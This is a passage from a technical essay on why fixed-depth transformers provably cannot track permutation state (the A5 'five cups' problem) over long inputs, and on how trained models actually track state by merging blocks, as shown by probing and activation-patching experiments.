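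The words "sufficiently large" also make the claim slightly stronger than the usual conjecture supports. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits fails at infinitely many lengths but could in principle succeed at infinitely many others. He et al. point this out and adopt a stronger assumption, under which every family fails at all sufficiently large lengths.

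Even the usual conjecture implies that, for every k, there are arbitrarily large values of n for which the family fails at every length from n to n^k. This is because a circuit that can handle a list of n permutations can also handle any shorter list, padded with permutations that change nothing. If, for some fixed k, every range from n to n^k contained a length at which the family succeeds, padding would give constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits for all lengths, which contradicts the conjecture.

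Neither version gives the length at which a particular 100-layer model starts to fail. The theorem also guarantees only one wrong answer at each of these lengths, so a model could still be right on almost every list unless the problem is also hard on average.

### The unproved step

By Barrington's theorem, the conjecture that NC1 contains more than TC0 is equivalent to saying that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits cannot solve the word problem for A5. Existing methods are far from proving it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no explicit lower bound is known for threshold circuits deeper than a small constant, and strong bounds are missing even at depth three. The circuit that reproduces a transformer can have a depth in the thousands.

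Theorists have weak lower bounds on the number of wires, the connections between gates. A threshold circuit of depth d that computes parity needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, where c is about 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is only about 1.00015. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that establishing bounds of this form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would separate TC0 from NC1. Nobody has managed to lower c, although the remaining gap looks small.

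*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* shows that avoiding the conjecture by arguing directly about ordinary feedforward networks would be no easier. A few ReLU units, the standard building blocks of such networks, can simulate a threshold gate, so a proof that some explicit yes-or-no problem needs ever deeper networks of polynomial size would also show that the problem is outside TC0. The partial converse by Merrill and Sabharwal has a similar consequence for transformers. A proof that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem, even if the input may include a suitable circuit description for each length, would settle the conjecture.

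A transformer uses the same weights for every input length, whereas a circuit family can have an unrelated design for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a stronger version of their theorem, in which one program, using memory only proportional to log n, can generate the circuits for all lengths. The bound on transformers therefore needs only the weaker assumption that circuits generated in this way cannot solve the five-cup problem. This assumption is also unproved. Allender showed in 1999 that threshold circuits under an even stricter condition cannot compute the permanent, a quantity defined for square tables of numbers, but computing the permanent is thought to be far harder than following five cups.

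If the conjecture is false, constant-depth circuits for the five-cup problem exist and this argument against transformers fails. Even then, a transformer might not be able to learn to use such a circuit.

### How many bits each number has

The bound also depends on limited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal note that earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on assumptions such as infinite precision, which lets a single number encode a whole text. A vector of c log n bits can record a position in the text, but it cannot hold a complete copy of a long input.

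In practice, models typically store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, regardless of the text's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore analyses transformers with constant precision. In this analysis, the computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number the format can represent. A tie goes to the number closer to zero, and a result that is too large becomes the largest number available. The computer adds numbers one at a time in a fixed order, rounding after each addition. Li and colleagues mention that it could also add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, as in a tree, but this is more complicated to analyse.

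Under these rules, attention can no longer count. Suppose the format keeps four significant binary digits and a running total goes up by 1 at a time. After 16 comes 17, but the nearest available numbers are 16 and 18, so the tie rule returns the total to 16, where it stays. More generally, if one running total is larger than another, adding the same number to both and rounding cannot reverse their order. Repeating an addition can therefore make a total settle on one value, but it can't make the total alternate between two values, which is needed to track odd and even. Constant-depth circuits can compute such sums without majority gates, and Li and colleagues prove that a forward pass then computes only functions in AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates.

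At constant precision, the impossibility result needs no conjecture, so it is more secure than the one for logarithmic precision. Parity is provably outside AC0, and it is a special case of the five-cup problem in which every step either swaps cups 1 and 2 or does nothing. He and colleagues use parity as their test case for this setting, and the known bounds imply that these transformers fail at all sufficiently large lengths. But the same argument applies with only two cups, so the result does not separate five cups from four, or nonsolvable groups from solvable ones.

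Whether logarithmic or constant precision better describes a real model depends on the length of the text. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so a 16-bit or 32-bit number has roughly the logarithmic precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assume. Constant precision is the better description when the text keeps growing and the number format stays the same.

However, the bound of c log n bits applies to the whole vector, and vectors in large models are long. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers contains 65,536 bits, so c would have to be about 3,300 for a text of a million tokens. The lookup tables in the proof would then have at least n^3,300 rows. Circuits that carried out the arithmetic directly would be much smaller, but Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that the constant could be large, and that for relatively small n their results do not rule out practical transformers solving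 difficult problems.

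## What the bound takes away from the argument

In its basic form, the theorem guarantees only that a transformer gives at least one wrong answer at each sufficiently large length. A single failure among the 60^n lists of n even permutations would hardly affect a model trained on text, which might never contain that list. Each of Barrington's lists also encodes a logical formula, and few writers produce anything so structured. The bound would have almost no effect on prediction if only such lists were hard, but a simple trick turns any list, however contrived, into a uniformly random one from which the original answer can still be recovered.

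### Turning any list into a random one

Suppose the task is to find the product y of a list g_1, …, g_n from A5. Choose n + 1 further members of A5 at random, h_0, …, h_n, and replace each g_i with

h_(i−1)^(−1) g_i h_i.

In the product of the new list, each h between two steps cancels with its own inverse. For three steps,

(h_0^(−1) g_1 h_1)(h_1^(−1) g_2 h_2)(h_2^(−1) g_3 h_3) = h_0^(−1) g_1 g_2 g_3 h_3.

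The new product is therefore h_0^(−1) y h_n, and anyone who knows h_0 and h_n can recover y from it.

The new list alone gives no information about the old one. Whatever g_i and h_(i−1) are, a random h_i makes the new step equally likely to be any of the 60 members of A5. Each step has its own h_i, so the new steps are independent. Even a thousand steps that do nothing become a thousand random permutations. Each replacement is a lookup on three symbols, so a circuit can make all of them at once in constant depth. Computer scientists call this a random self-reduction, because it reduces any instance of a problem to random instances of the same problem. Miles and Viola (2014), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, credit a version of it to Kilian's 1988 work.

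Suppose that constant-depth circuits could find the product of 90% of random lists at every length. A larger circuit could then take any list, make many randomised copies of it, run the smaller circuit on all of them in parallel, undo the h's and take the most common answer. Each copy has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, even if the smaller circuit fails on the original list. If the number of copies grows in proportion to n, the chance that the most common answer is wrong falls below 60^(−n). There are 60^n lists, so some fixed choice of the h's works for all of them. The larger circuit still has constant depth and polynomial size but is always correct, which contradicts the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

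The vote also works at much lower accuracy. If the smaller circuit's answer on a randomised list is off by a permutation ε, the answer after the h's cancel is off by h_0 ε h_0^(−1). Since h_0 is random, the errors spread evenly over all permutations of this form. In A5, there are at least 12 of these whenever ε is not the identity, so each wrong answer receives at most a twelfth of the wrong votes. The correct answer therefore wins whenever the accuracy exceeds 1/13.

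Below that level, choosing the answer with the most votes can fail. Suppose the circuit is right on 5% of random lists and all its errors fall into one set of 12. Each of the 12 wrong answers then gets 7.9% of the votes, more than the correct one. But the pattern is the same for every list: one answer gets 5%, 12 get 7.9% and 47 get none. The larger circuit can therefore store this pattern in advance and identify the answer with 5% as the correct one.

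He and colleagues prove that this kind of pattern matching works whenever the accuracy exceeds 1/60 by at least n^(−k), for any constant k. It could fail only if multiplying every answer by some non-identity permutation u left the pattern almost unchanged. Because h_0 is random, the pattern would then also be almost unchanged under every permutation of the form huh^(−1), and under all products of these and their inverses. In A5, these products include all 60 members, so each answer would get about one vote in 60, and the circuit would do no better than guessing.

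### The ceiling of a task

Miles and Viola had already obtained a stronger result while working on cryptography. They wanted to protect a device from an attacker who can measure something about its inner workings, such as how many wires carry a 1. Their device encodes each bit as a list of permutations from A5 whose product is the identity for 0 and another chosen permutation for 1. The encoding is secure if the attacker cannot tell from the measurement which of the two products a list has.

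The theorem covers constant-depth threshold circuits of size at most n^k that output at most k log n bits. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for every k there are infinitely many lengths n at which the output of any such circuit contains almost no information about the list's product. For any permutation α, the probability that the output falls in a given set differs by at most n^(−k) between random lists with product α and random lists in general.

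A circuit that predicted the product better than chance would violate this, because it would output some α noticeably more often on lists whose product is α. He and colleagues use this result to bound the accuracy of transformers. They define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach:

shallow_n(d, s) = sup Pr[C(x) = y(x)].

Here x is an input of length n drawn from the task's distribution, y(x) is the correct answer, and C can be any circuit, with or without random bits, of depth at most d and size at most n^s. The definition fixes d and s first because at any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer.

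He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits answers every input correctly.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by at least some fixed amount on all sufficiently long inputs.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling on long inputs is no higher than chance, apart from a difference that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

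| Task | Chance | Ceiling on long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions, random turns | 1/60 | 1 | None |
| A5, nearly always with at most three steps that move anything | Depends on the lists | Close to 1 | Inherently serial |
| S5, random permutations | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, random permutations | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

For S5, the ceiling is twice the guessing rate because a shallow circuit can compute parity. It counts the odd permutations in the list to find whether the product is odd or even, then guesses among the 60 permutations with that parity. Pattern matching cannot rule this out, because such a circuit can spread its votes evenly over 60 answers and give none to the other 60, and multiplying by any even permutation leaves this pattern unchanged. Miles and Viola chose A5 over S5 because parity alone would let an attacker distinguish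 many products in S5.

The second row shows that the group alone doesn't determine the ceiling. If at most three steps in a list change anything, a circuit can find them by counting, retrieve them and multiply them, however many empty steps separate them. Every shallow circuit still fails on lists with many changes, but these are too rare to affect the average much.

A text about cups is more likely to contain random swaps than uniformly random permutations, but the ceiling is still 1/60. There are 10 possible swaps, so four random swaps in a row have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing any given even permutation. A5 consists of the 60 even permutations, so a block of four swaps behaves like a uniformly random member of A5 with a probability of at least 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. A long text contains many such blocks, and a circuit that could follow the whole text could also multiply these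 random members of A5.

The ceilings for S5 and A5 rest on the stronger form of the conjecture, under which failure occurs at all sufficiently large lengths. The usual form guarantees the same limits only at infinitely many lengths. Confidence in conjectures of this kind has shifted in 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. That lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%. Neither result settles whether TC0 and NC1 differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including one on depth-three circuits but none on that question.

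At constant precision, the average-case limits also hold without a conjecture. Miles and Viola prove that AC0 circuits cannot distinguish products in A5, and He and colleagues use a known theorem to show that such circuits predict the parity of random bits barely better than chance.

### From accuracy to prediction loss

He et al. bound accuracy, and their result implies a bound on the pretraining loss, the average of −log p. The derivation below is not in their paper.

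Let p(x) be the probability that a transformer gives to the correct final arrangement after a list x. A program that samples an answer from the model's probabilities is right with probability p(x), so its accuracy on random lists is the average of p(x). Sampling also takes only constant depth. A circuit can add up the probabilities in order and pick the first answer at which the running total exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. He and colleagues use such a sampler to prove that a constant number of forward passes, with sampling after each, is still a shallow circuit. The ceiling therefore limits the average of p(x) on long random lists from S5:

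E[p(x)] ≤ 1/60 + n^(−k).

Jensen's inequality states that for a curve that bends upwards, such as −log p, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. It follows that

E[−log₂ p(x)] ≥ −log₂ E[p(x)] ≥ −log₂(1/60 + n^(−k)),

which approaches log₂ 60, or about 5.91 bits, as n grows. (One bit is about 0.69 in the natural units used earlier.) The correction is small. If n^(−k) were 0.001, the minimum would be 5.82 bits.

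The model predicts an answer such as "E C A D B" one letter at a time, with a separate pass for each of the five letters. The total depth is still constant over five passes, and the losses for the letters add up to the loss for the whole arrangement. The table gives the average loss in bits for three ways of predicting the arrangement.

| Predictor | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Letter 5 | Total |
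|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 2.322 | 2.000 | 1.585 | 1.000 | 0 | 6.907 |
| Computes only parity | 2.322 | 2.000 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 5.907 |
| Tracks the arrangement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parity helps only with the fourth letter, because once the first three are in place, two arrangements are possible, one even and one odd. On long random lists, no transformer of fixed depth can have a total much lower than the one in the middle row, regardless of its weights or how much text it was trained on.

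If the text asks only what cup 1 holds, knowing the permutation's parity doesn't help, because each letter is equally likely to be there whether the permutation is even or odd. By Miles and Viola's theorem, a shallow circuit's answer is almost independent of the product, so on long random lists from A5 it is right barely more than one time in five. Its loss can't fall much below the log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uniform guessing. The same limit holds for S5, because choosing the h's from S5 turns any list from A5 into a random list from S5.

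These limits apply only to the tokens that report the state. In a text with 1,000 random swaps followed by the final arrangement, each swap is one of 10 equally likely possibilities, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on each swap and about 3,322 bits in total. Having no information about the final arrangement except its parity adds 5.91 bits, less than 0.2%. A fixed-depth model could therefore come very close to the lowest possible average loss on the whole text without tracking the full arrangement.

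### What can still be inferred

According to the prediction argument, a predictor with low loss where the continuation depends on the state must compute something that distinguishes the states. This holds for any architecture, and the bound does not affect it. But the argument also assumes, without stating it, that the architecture can reach low loss on the text in question, and the bound removes that premise. On long random lists from S5, every fixed-depth transformer is at least about 5.9 bits worse than a perfect tracker when it reports the arrangement. Because the model is not near-optimal on those tokens, near-optimality can't be used to infer that it has the state. Low average loss over the whole text doesn't support the inference either, since the arrangement contributes so little to the average.

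A measured loss still supports a conclusion, and a lower loss supports a stronger one. A random arrangement of five letters contains log₂ 120, or 6.91 bits, of information. If a model's average loss on the arrangement is ℓ bits, its predictions must contain at least 6.91 − ℓ bits of information about the arrangement. A loss of zero would show that the predictions determine the arrangement. At the limit of 5.91 bits, the predictions contain at least one bit, which parity can supply. This version of the argument doesn't assume optimality, but it applies only to the kinds and lengths of list for which someone has measured the loss.

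A fixed-depth model can track partial state such as parity at every length, and some trained models compute it. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on S5 to give the product so far after every step, without writing out any reasoning. Five of eight training runs learned parity at 64 steps, all eight did at 128, and none of three did at 256. The runs that learned parity predicted the full product correctly 1.5% to 2.0% of the time, around the 1.67% expected from knowing parity alone. The others were right 0.7% to 1.0% of the time, around the guessing rate of 0.83%.

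When the final product was the only training target, the model did not learn parity on lists of 16 to 64 steps. A linear probe on its activations also failed to decode parity, with an accuracy of 47% to 53%. This direct evidence about the network's internals shows that a model may lack even the partial state that its depth allows.

A high ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee success. For A4 × Z5, a solvable group with 60 members that combines the even permutations of four objects with the rotations of a five-position dial, the ceiling is 1. Yet the models trained by He and colleagues gave the correct product only a quarter of the time at 128 steps. They learned to narrow the product to four candidates almost perfectly, then guessed among them.

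*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap between what weights can express and what training finds. In its cycle task, a model sees the edges of a graph that is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points, and has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a small part of the input gives the model no useful hint. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7 (a graph of only 14 points).

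Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task only if a fixed number of input tokens, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives some information about the answer. Under technical assumptions, they prove that transformers cannot efficiently learn a variant of the cycle task, which fails this condition. The A5 word problem resembles the cycle task in one way, which is that knowing any n − 1 steps of a random list of n leaves all 60 products equally likely. Training may therefore have difficulty finding suitable weights even at lengths where they exist.

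A transformer could still keep an exact record of the state on short lists, because the upper bounds hold only for sufficiently large n. In work by He and colleagues, deeper models also stayed accurate on longer lists than shallower ones did.

The bound also doesn't affect evidence taken directly from activations. Researchers used probes and interventions to find the board in Othello-GPT and the street map in the random-walk taxi model, without assuming that either network predicts optimally. Those measurements concern particular networks on particular inputs, so a theorem about long lists of permutations doesn't contradict them.

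The bound does imply, however, that probing the final position must fail on long random lists from A5. A constant-depth circuit computes the vector at each position, and at logarithmic precision that vector contains only c log n bits. Miles and Viola's theorem covers outputs of that size, so the vector at the final position has almost the same distribution whatever the product is. No probe, no matter how complicated, could decode the product from it much better than chance. The theorem therefore shows that the state is absent from this vector, not just that the argument for its presence fails.

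A shallow probe that receives the vectors at all positions still fails, because together with the transformer it forms another constant-depth circuit. A sufficiently deep probe could recover the list from the vectors and multiply the permutations itself, but we would learn little about the transformer from its success.

### Two claims that go too far

The bound concerns tracking the current state through a long list of updates, when the model has to answer in one pass and the updates combine as permutations of five objects do. It does not show that transformers cannot have world models. For a light switch, a dial with 60 positions or four shuffled cups, a transformer with suitable weights can track the state exactly, however many updates there are.

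The claim also rests on a confusion between the state of a world and its rules. A transformer could correctly represent the effect of every possible swap and still be unable to combine a million swaps in one pass. By Richens and colleagues' definition, it would have a complete world model of the cups, even though it would lack their current arrangement on long lists of swaps.

Even if worst cases are rare, the bound is still relevant to real models, because random self-reduction shows that a shallow circuit does no better than the bound allows on uniformly random lists. Adding parameters doesn't help if they only make the layers wider, since the bound already allows any polynomial size. Sampling a thousand answers and taking the most common one doesn't help either, because the samples run in parallel and so add size to the circuit but not depth.

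Adding layers helps, and logarithmic depth is enough for five cups, so the bound is less restrictive for worlds with only a few objects. If the number of objects grows with the list, even logarithmic depth appears to be too little. Miles (2013), in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1*, proved that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot distinguish lists with different products in that case, assuming that NC1 differs from L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n.

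A better reason to doubt the bound's relevance is that real texts may rarely contain long runs of updates that all matter. If a text restates the arrangement every ten swaps, a model never has to combine more than ten swaps. But this defence depends on what the text contains, whereas the argument from prediction was supposed to apply to any text that describes a changing situation.

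## Inputs of limited length and the methods that trained models find

Every real text has a finite length, and the bound allows a transformer with enough layers to be right on all texts up to any given length. The number of layers it needs depends on its method. A 100-layer transformer could in principle handle more than eight million swaps by merging them in pairs, compared with about 100 if it processed one swap per layer.

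### Merging swaps inside a transformer

The logarithmic-depth circuit for the five cups merges the swaps in a tree, which takes 20 rounds for a million swaps. A language model needs a variant of this tree, because it makes a prediction at every position and attention only reaches backwards. In the first round, each position merges its own swap with the one before it. In the second round, each position merges its result with the result from two positions back, and in the third, with the result from four positions back. After k rounds, the vector at each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^k swaps, or of all the swaps so far if there are fewer.

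The table shows this for the three swaps in the earlier example and a fourth swap, of cups 3 and 4. Each entry shows how the permutation stored at that position would rearrange A B C D E.

| Position | Swap | Input | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cups 1 and 2 | B A C D E | B A C D E | B A C D E |
| 2 | Cups 2 and 3 | A C B D E | B C A D E | B C A D E |
| 3 | Cups 1 and 5 | E B C D A | E C B D A | E C A D B |
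| 4 | Cups 3 and 4 | A B D C E | E B D C A | E C D A B |

The last column gives the true arrangement after each swap. The column before it contains arrangements that the cups never have, such as E C B D A at position 3. That entry is the joint effect of the second and third swaps, which doesn't depend on the first. Position 3 can therefore compute it without waiting for the state after swap 1, which is how the method saves depth.

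Liu and colleagues proved that the same idea works for every machine with a finite set of states Q. Each input symbol defines a function from the current state to the next, and the transformer composes these functions instead of following the states. For inputs of length T, it needs a depth of O(log T), vectors with O(|Q|) entries, and O(|Q|²) units in the small network that processes each position.

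Their construction uses different weights for each input length, leaves out residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and relies on unusual position encodings. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes these restrictions with a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and whose weights work at every length. It uses eight layers per round and nine more at the end, or 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 in total, where the brackets mean rounding up. Some of these layers work out which positions to combine in each round, which involves dividing whole numbers and taking remainders. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so some of this information can be built in, which reduces the total to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5.

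| Updates | Rounds | Layers, same weights in every round | Layers, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 33 | 17 |
| 64 | 6 | 57 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 169 | 85 |

Under the second formula, an ordinary 32-layer model with suitable weights can follow 64 updates, and an 80-layer model can follow 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it does not round up the number of rounds. These figures assume that each update is a single token. A sentence such as "Swap cups 1 and 2" takes several, but at eight tokens per swap the tree needs only three more rounds.

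The bound therefore does not rule out exact tracking of five cups at the input lengths people use. The constructions assume that numbers have about log n bits and that attention can concentrate entirely on the highest-scoring positions. These assumptions are not far-fetched, but the constructions prove only that suitable weights exist.

### How many steps trained models follow

He and colleagues measured how far small transformers can track the product of a random list of permutations from A5 without writing out any reasoning. During training, the models received the correct product so far at every position. The researchers then found the last position up to which a model was right at least 90% of the time at every step. This was about position 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These values hardly changed with the length of the list, so a four-layer model given 128 permutations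 computed the product reliably for only about the first 30.

Merrill and Sabharwal ran a larger experiment, with seven depths from 6 to 24 layers and 100 million training lists of up to 1,024 permutations. For each depth, they took the best run and recorded the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time. The results fit the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n the number of steps (r² = 0.93). Each doubling of the length therefore cost 4.8 layers, a little more than the four in their construction for ordinary transformers.

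| Layers | Steps guaranteed by the construction | Steps on the fitted line of Merrill and Sabharwal | Steps measured by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 8 |
| 4 | – | – | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 23 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 31 | 110 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 | – |
| 24 | 16 | 313 | – |

Both sets of trained models handled much longer inputs than the construction guarantees at the same depth. At eight layers, one set handled inputs more than three times as long as the other did. The accuracy thresholds and training methods differed, so neither column shows the longest input that a given depth can handle.

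The two-layer result shows that trained models do not just merge pairs, since two rounds of pairs would cover only four steps. Merging three permutations at a time would cover nine. A lookup table for triples has 60³ = 216,000 rows, compared with 3,600 for pairs, and each further permutation multiplies the number of rows by 60. Extra width can therefore replace a little depth, but the width needed grows quickly. When Merrill and Sabharwal kept the depth at six layers and widened the vectors from 128 to 1,024 entries, each doubling of the width added only about seven steps. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with about 2^49 entries to match a 24-layer model with 512.

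Liu and colleagues had already shown that training can find shallow solutions. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 different machines on inputs of length 100. For every machine, including those based on A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new inputs. The models were trained on at most a million sequences, a negligible share of the possible ones, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The best model still reached 99.6% on a version of the S5 task that revealed only one value of the current permutation after each step, much as a text might mention only what is in cup 1.

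These solutions were fragile, however. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as training continued. On parity, which depends only on the number of ones, accuracy fell when the share of ones in the input differed from the share in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was odd or even, which fails for counts that rarely or never came up in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but didn't solve the problem.

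The successful models also had far more feedback than ordinary text provides, since few stories restate the situation after every event. When Liu and colleagues revealed the S5 state at only a random fraction of the positions, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution if that fraction was small. In a more extreme test by He and colleagues, the final product was the only target, and the models did no better than guessing on any of the four groups. One of the tasks they failed was the dial with 60 positions on lists of only eight turns, which the same kind of model learned when it received the running total at every step.

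He and colleagues tested large models trained on ordinary text by giving Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A5 problem in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, listed 4 to 16 rotations, and included a table of where each rotation leads from every orientation. When the models had to answer immediately, none was right more than 3% of the time, however many rotations were listed. Guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. The models did equally badly when the table described the dial.

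The bound can't explain a failure after four rotations on a dial. The failure suggests that pretraining had not given these models a method for following unfamiliar updates in one pass, even over a few steps. But the test was hard, because the models had to look up each rotation in a long table and their developers had trained them to reason in text before answering. They might do better on familiar updates such as cup swaps.

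### Telling the methods apart

High accuracy doesn't show how a model arrives at the state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in models that had learned to multiply permutations of three or five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. For each number of objects, they generated a million lists of 100 permutations and trained the model on 90% of the lists to give the current state after every permutation.

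They considered four methods, which leave different traces in the layers.

| Method | How it works | Layers needed for T steps | State that a probe should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer applies one more permutation | About T | Correct for one more step per layer |
| Parallel | A fixed number of layers counts over the whole list | Constant, but only for three objects | Correct for all steps from a fixed layer on |
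| Associative | Each layer merges neighbouring blocks | About log₂ T | Correct for twice as many steps per layer |
| Parity-associative | Early layers compute parity, and later ones merge blocks to find the rest | About log₂ T | As above, but parity is correct for all steps early on |

The associative method is the tree described above. The parity-associative method first finds the parity by counting, which leaves 60 possible arrangements of five objects. It then merges blocks to decide among them.

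To distinguish the methods, Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the current state and its parity from the vector at the last position in each layer. In all the models, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from merging. The models fell into two groups by the results of the parity probe. In one group, parity became readable in the early or middle layers, well before the state. In the other, parity was linearly encoded only in the last layer or not at all.

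To test whether the models used this information, the researchers turned to a technique called activation patching. They took a list and changed its first permutation, which changes the final state. They then ran the model on the altered list, but at one layer replaced the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the original list. If D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer, the effect of the replacement is

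(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered).

A value of 1 means the replaced activations fully restored the original answer, and 0 means they made no difference. If D were 6 on the original list, −6 on the altered one and 0 after patching, the effect would be 0.5.

In a model that merges blocks, information about the first permutation moves to the right through the layers. The block that contains it ends within the first two positions after one round, the first four after two, and the first eight after three. To restore the original answer, the researchers should therefore have to replace a stretch that roughly doubles in length with each layer. In a sequential model, the stretch would grow by one position per layer.

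Some models showed the doubling pattern. Others also had a middle region where patching had about half the full effect, as the parity-associative method predicts. Beyond the early layers, the last position has already computed the parity of the altered list, so patching earlier positions can restore everything about the answer except its parity. When Li and colleagues used only pairs of lists whose final states had the same parity, the extra region disappeared and the plain doubling pattern remained. Grouping the models by probing always gave the same result as grouping them by patching.

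Attention patterns provided further evidence. In a parity-associative model for five objects, two heads (separate attention units within a layer) attended more to odd permutations than to even ones at more than 80% of the list lengths tested. In an associative model, no head did so at more than about 6% of lengths. Attention in associative models also formed tree-like patterns, with the important positions farther apart in later layers.

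Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation in any model. They also found no purely parallel method, even for three objects, where a constant number of layers would be enough. They caution that these traces are necessary but not sufficient evidence for a method, and that the mechanism is probably more complicated. For example, in models that tracked parity separately for five objects, the remaining information formed four clusters by one object's final position, with two of its five possible positions sharing a cluster. They suspect that this part relies on a brittle rule or on memorisation.

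The two kinds of model also behaved differently on lists of new lengths. Both were almost perfect up to roughly the training length and then got worse abruptly. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity dropped at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the state right. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists. In one experiment with three objects, the researchers trained five models on the first 10 steps, then 25, 50 and 100. All five were perfect at 25 steps, but only the two that went on to use the associative method could then handle 50 steps without further training.

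The difference appeared early in training. Associative models improved on parity and state together, while parity-associative models learned parity across all 100 steps before learning the state. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which method a model learned, but model size had little influence. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

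Pretraining may favour one method of tracking state without containing any examples of the task. Li and colleagues also pretrained models on artificial documents that only mixed tokens from four "topics", with no changing state to follow, and these models always learned the associative method afterwards. Pretraining on uniformly random tokens had no such effect. Pythia's use of the associative method therefore doesn't show that ordinary text taught it to track state by merging blocks. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in natural language.

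### A solvable group that is hard in practice

For each input length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers with which a transformer exceeded 90% accuracy. This number grew with length on A5, as expected from the bound. But it also grew on the solvable group A4 × Z5, where the bound allows a fixed number of layers to suffice at every length.

This makes the A5 measurements weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. They are consistent with it, but needing more layers for longer lists can't be a sign of nonsolvability if models also need more layers when the group is solvable.

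Merrill and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that transformers cannot express everything in TC0, and that A4 × Z5 is among the exceptions. The other is that suitable weights exist but training has difficulty finding them. The constructions by Liu and colleagues count against the first explanation, because they include a transformer of constant depth for every solvable machine. However, its width grows in proportion to the length of the list, mainly to store the remainder for each count. A model of fixed width and depth could still lack the capacity for long enough lists.

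The experiments with three objects suggest why training does not find the constant-depth solution. Permutations of three objects also form a solvable group, yet every model that Li and colleagues could classify merged blocks, with or without separately calculating parity. Merging works for any group and does not use the structure that makes some groups solvable. A model that merges blocks on A4 × Z5 will therefore need more layers for longer lists, just as it does on A5.

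By contrast, the four-layer models of He and colleagues only narrowed the product on A4 × Z5 to four candidates from position 16 onward, and guessed among them. They had therefore learned a first round of counting but not the second, which would identify the product.

On A5, where no such first round exists, models of the same depth tracked the state exactly for about 30 steps. So between positions 16 and 30, they did better on A5 than on A4 × Z5, even though A5 is harder in theory. One possible reason is that learning the easy partial answer reduces the training loss quickly, and the rest of the problem may then be harder to learn, as it seemed to be in the parity-associative models. Nobody has tested this explanation on A4 × Z5.

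By contrast, Merrill and colleagues' transformers did at least as well on A4 × Z5 as on A5 at the same depth. Their training data always included all 3,600 products of two elements, which may have helped the models learn to merge pairs. A group's solvability predicts what a transformer could do on very long lists much better than it predicts what a small trained model does on lists of 100 elements.

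### A state that arrives late

Models that merge blocks track the state of the world up to a length that depends on their depth and training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the state was decodable from the late layers, and patching showed that the predictions depended on the merged blocks that led to it. The claims about output and decodability therefore hold for such models on inputs of limited length. The claim that a model updates the state step by step does not hold even on these inputs, because at each token the model works out the state again from blocks of earlier updates instead of starting from the finished state at the previous token.

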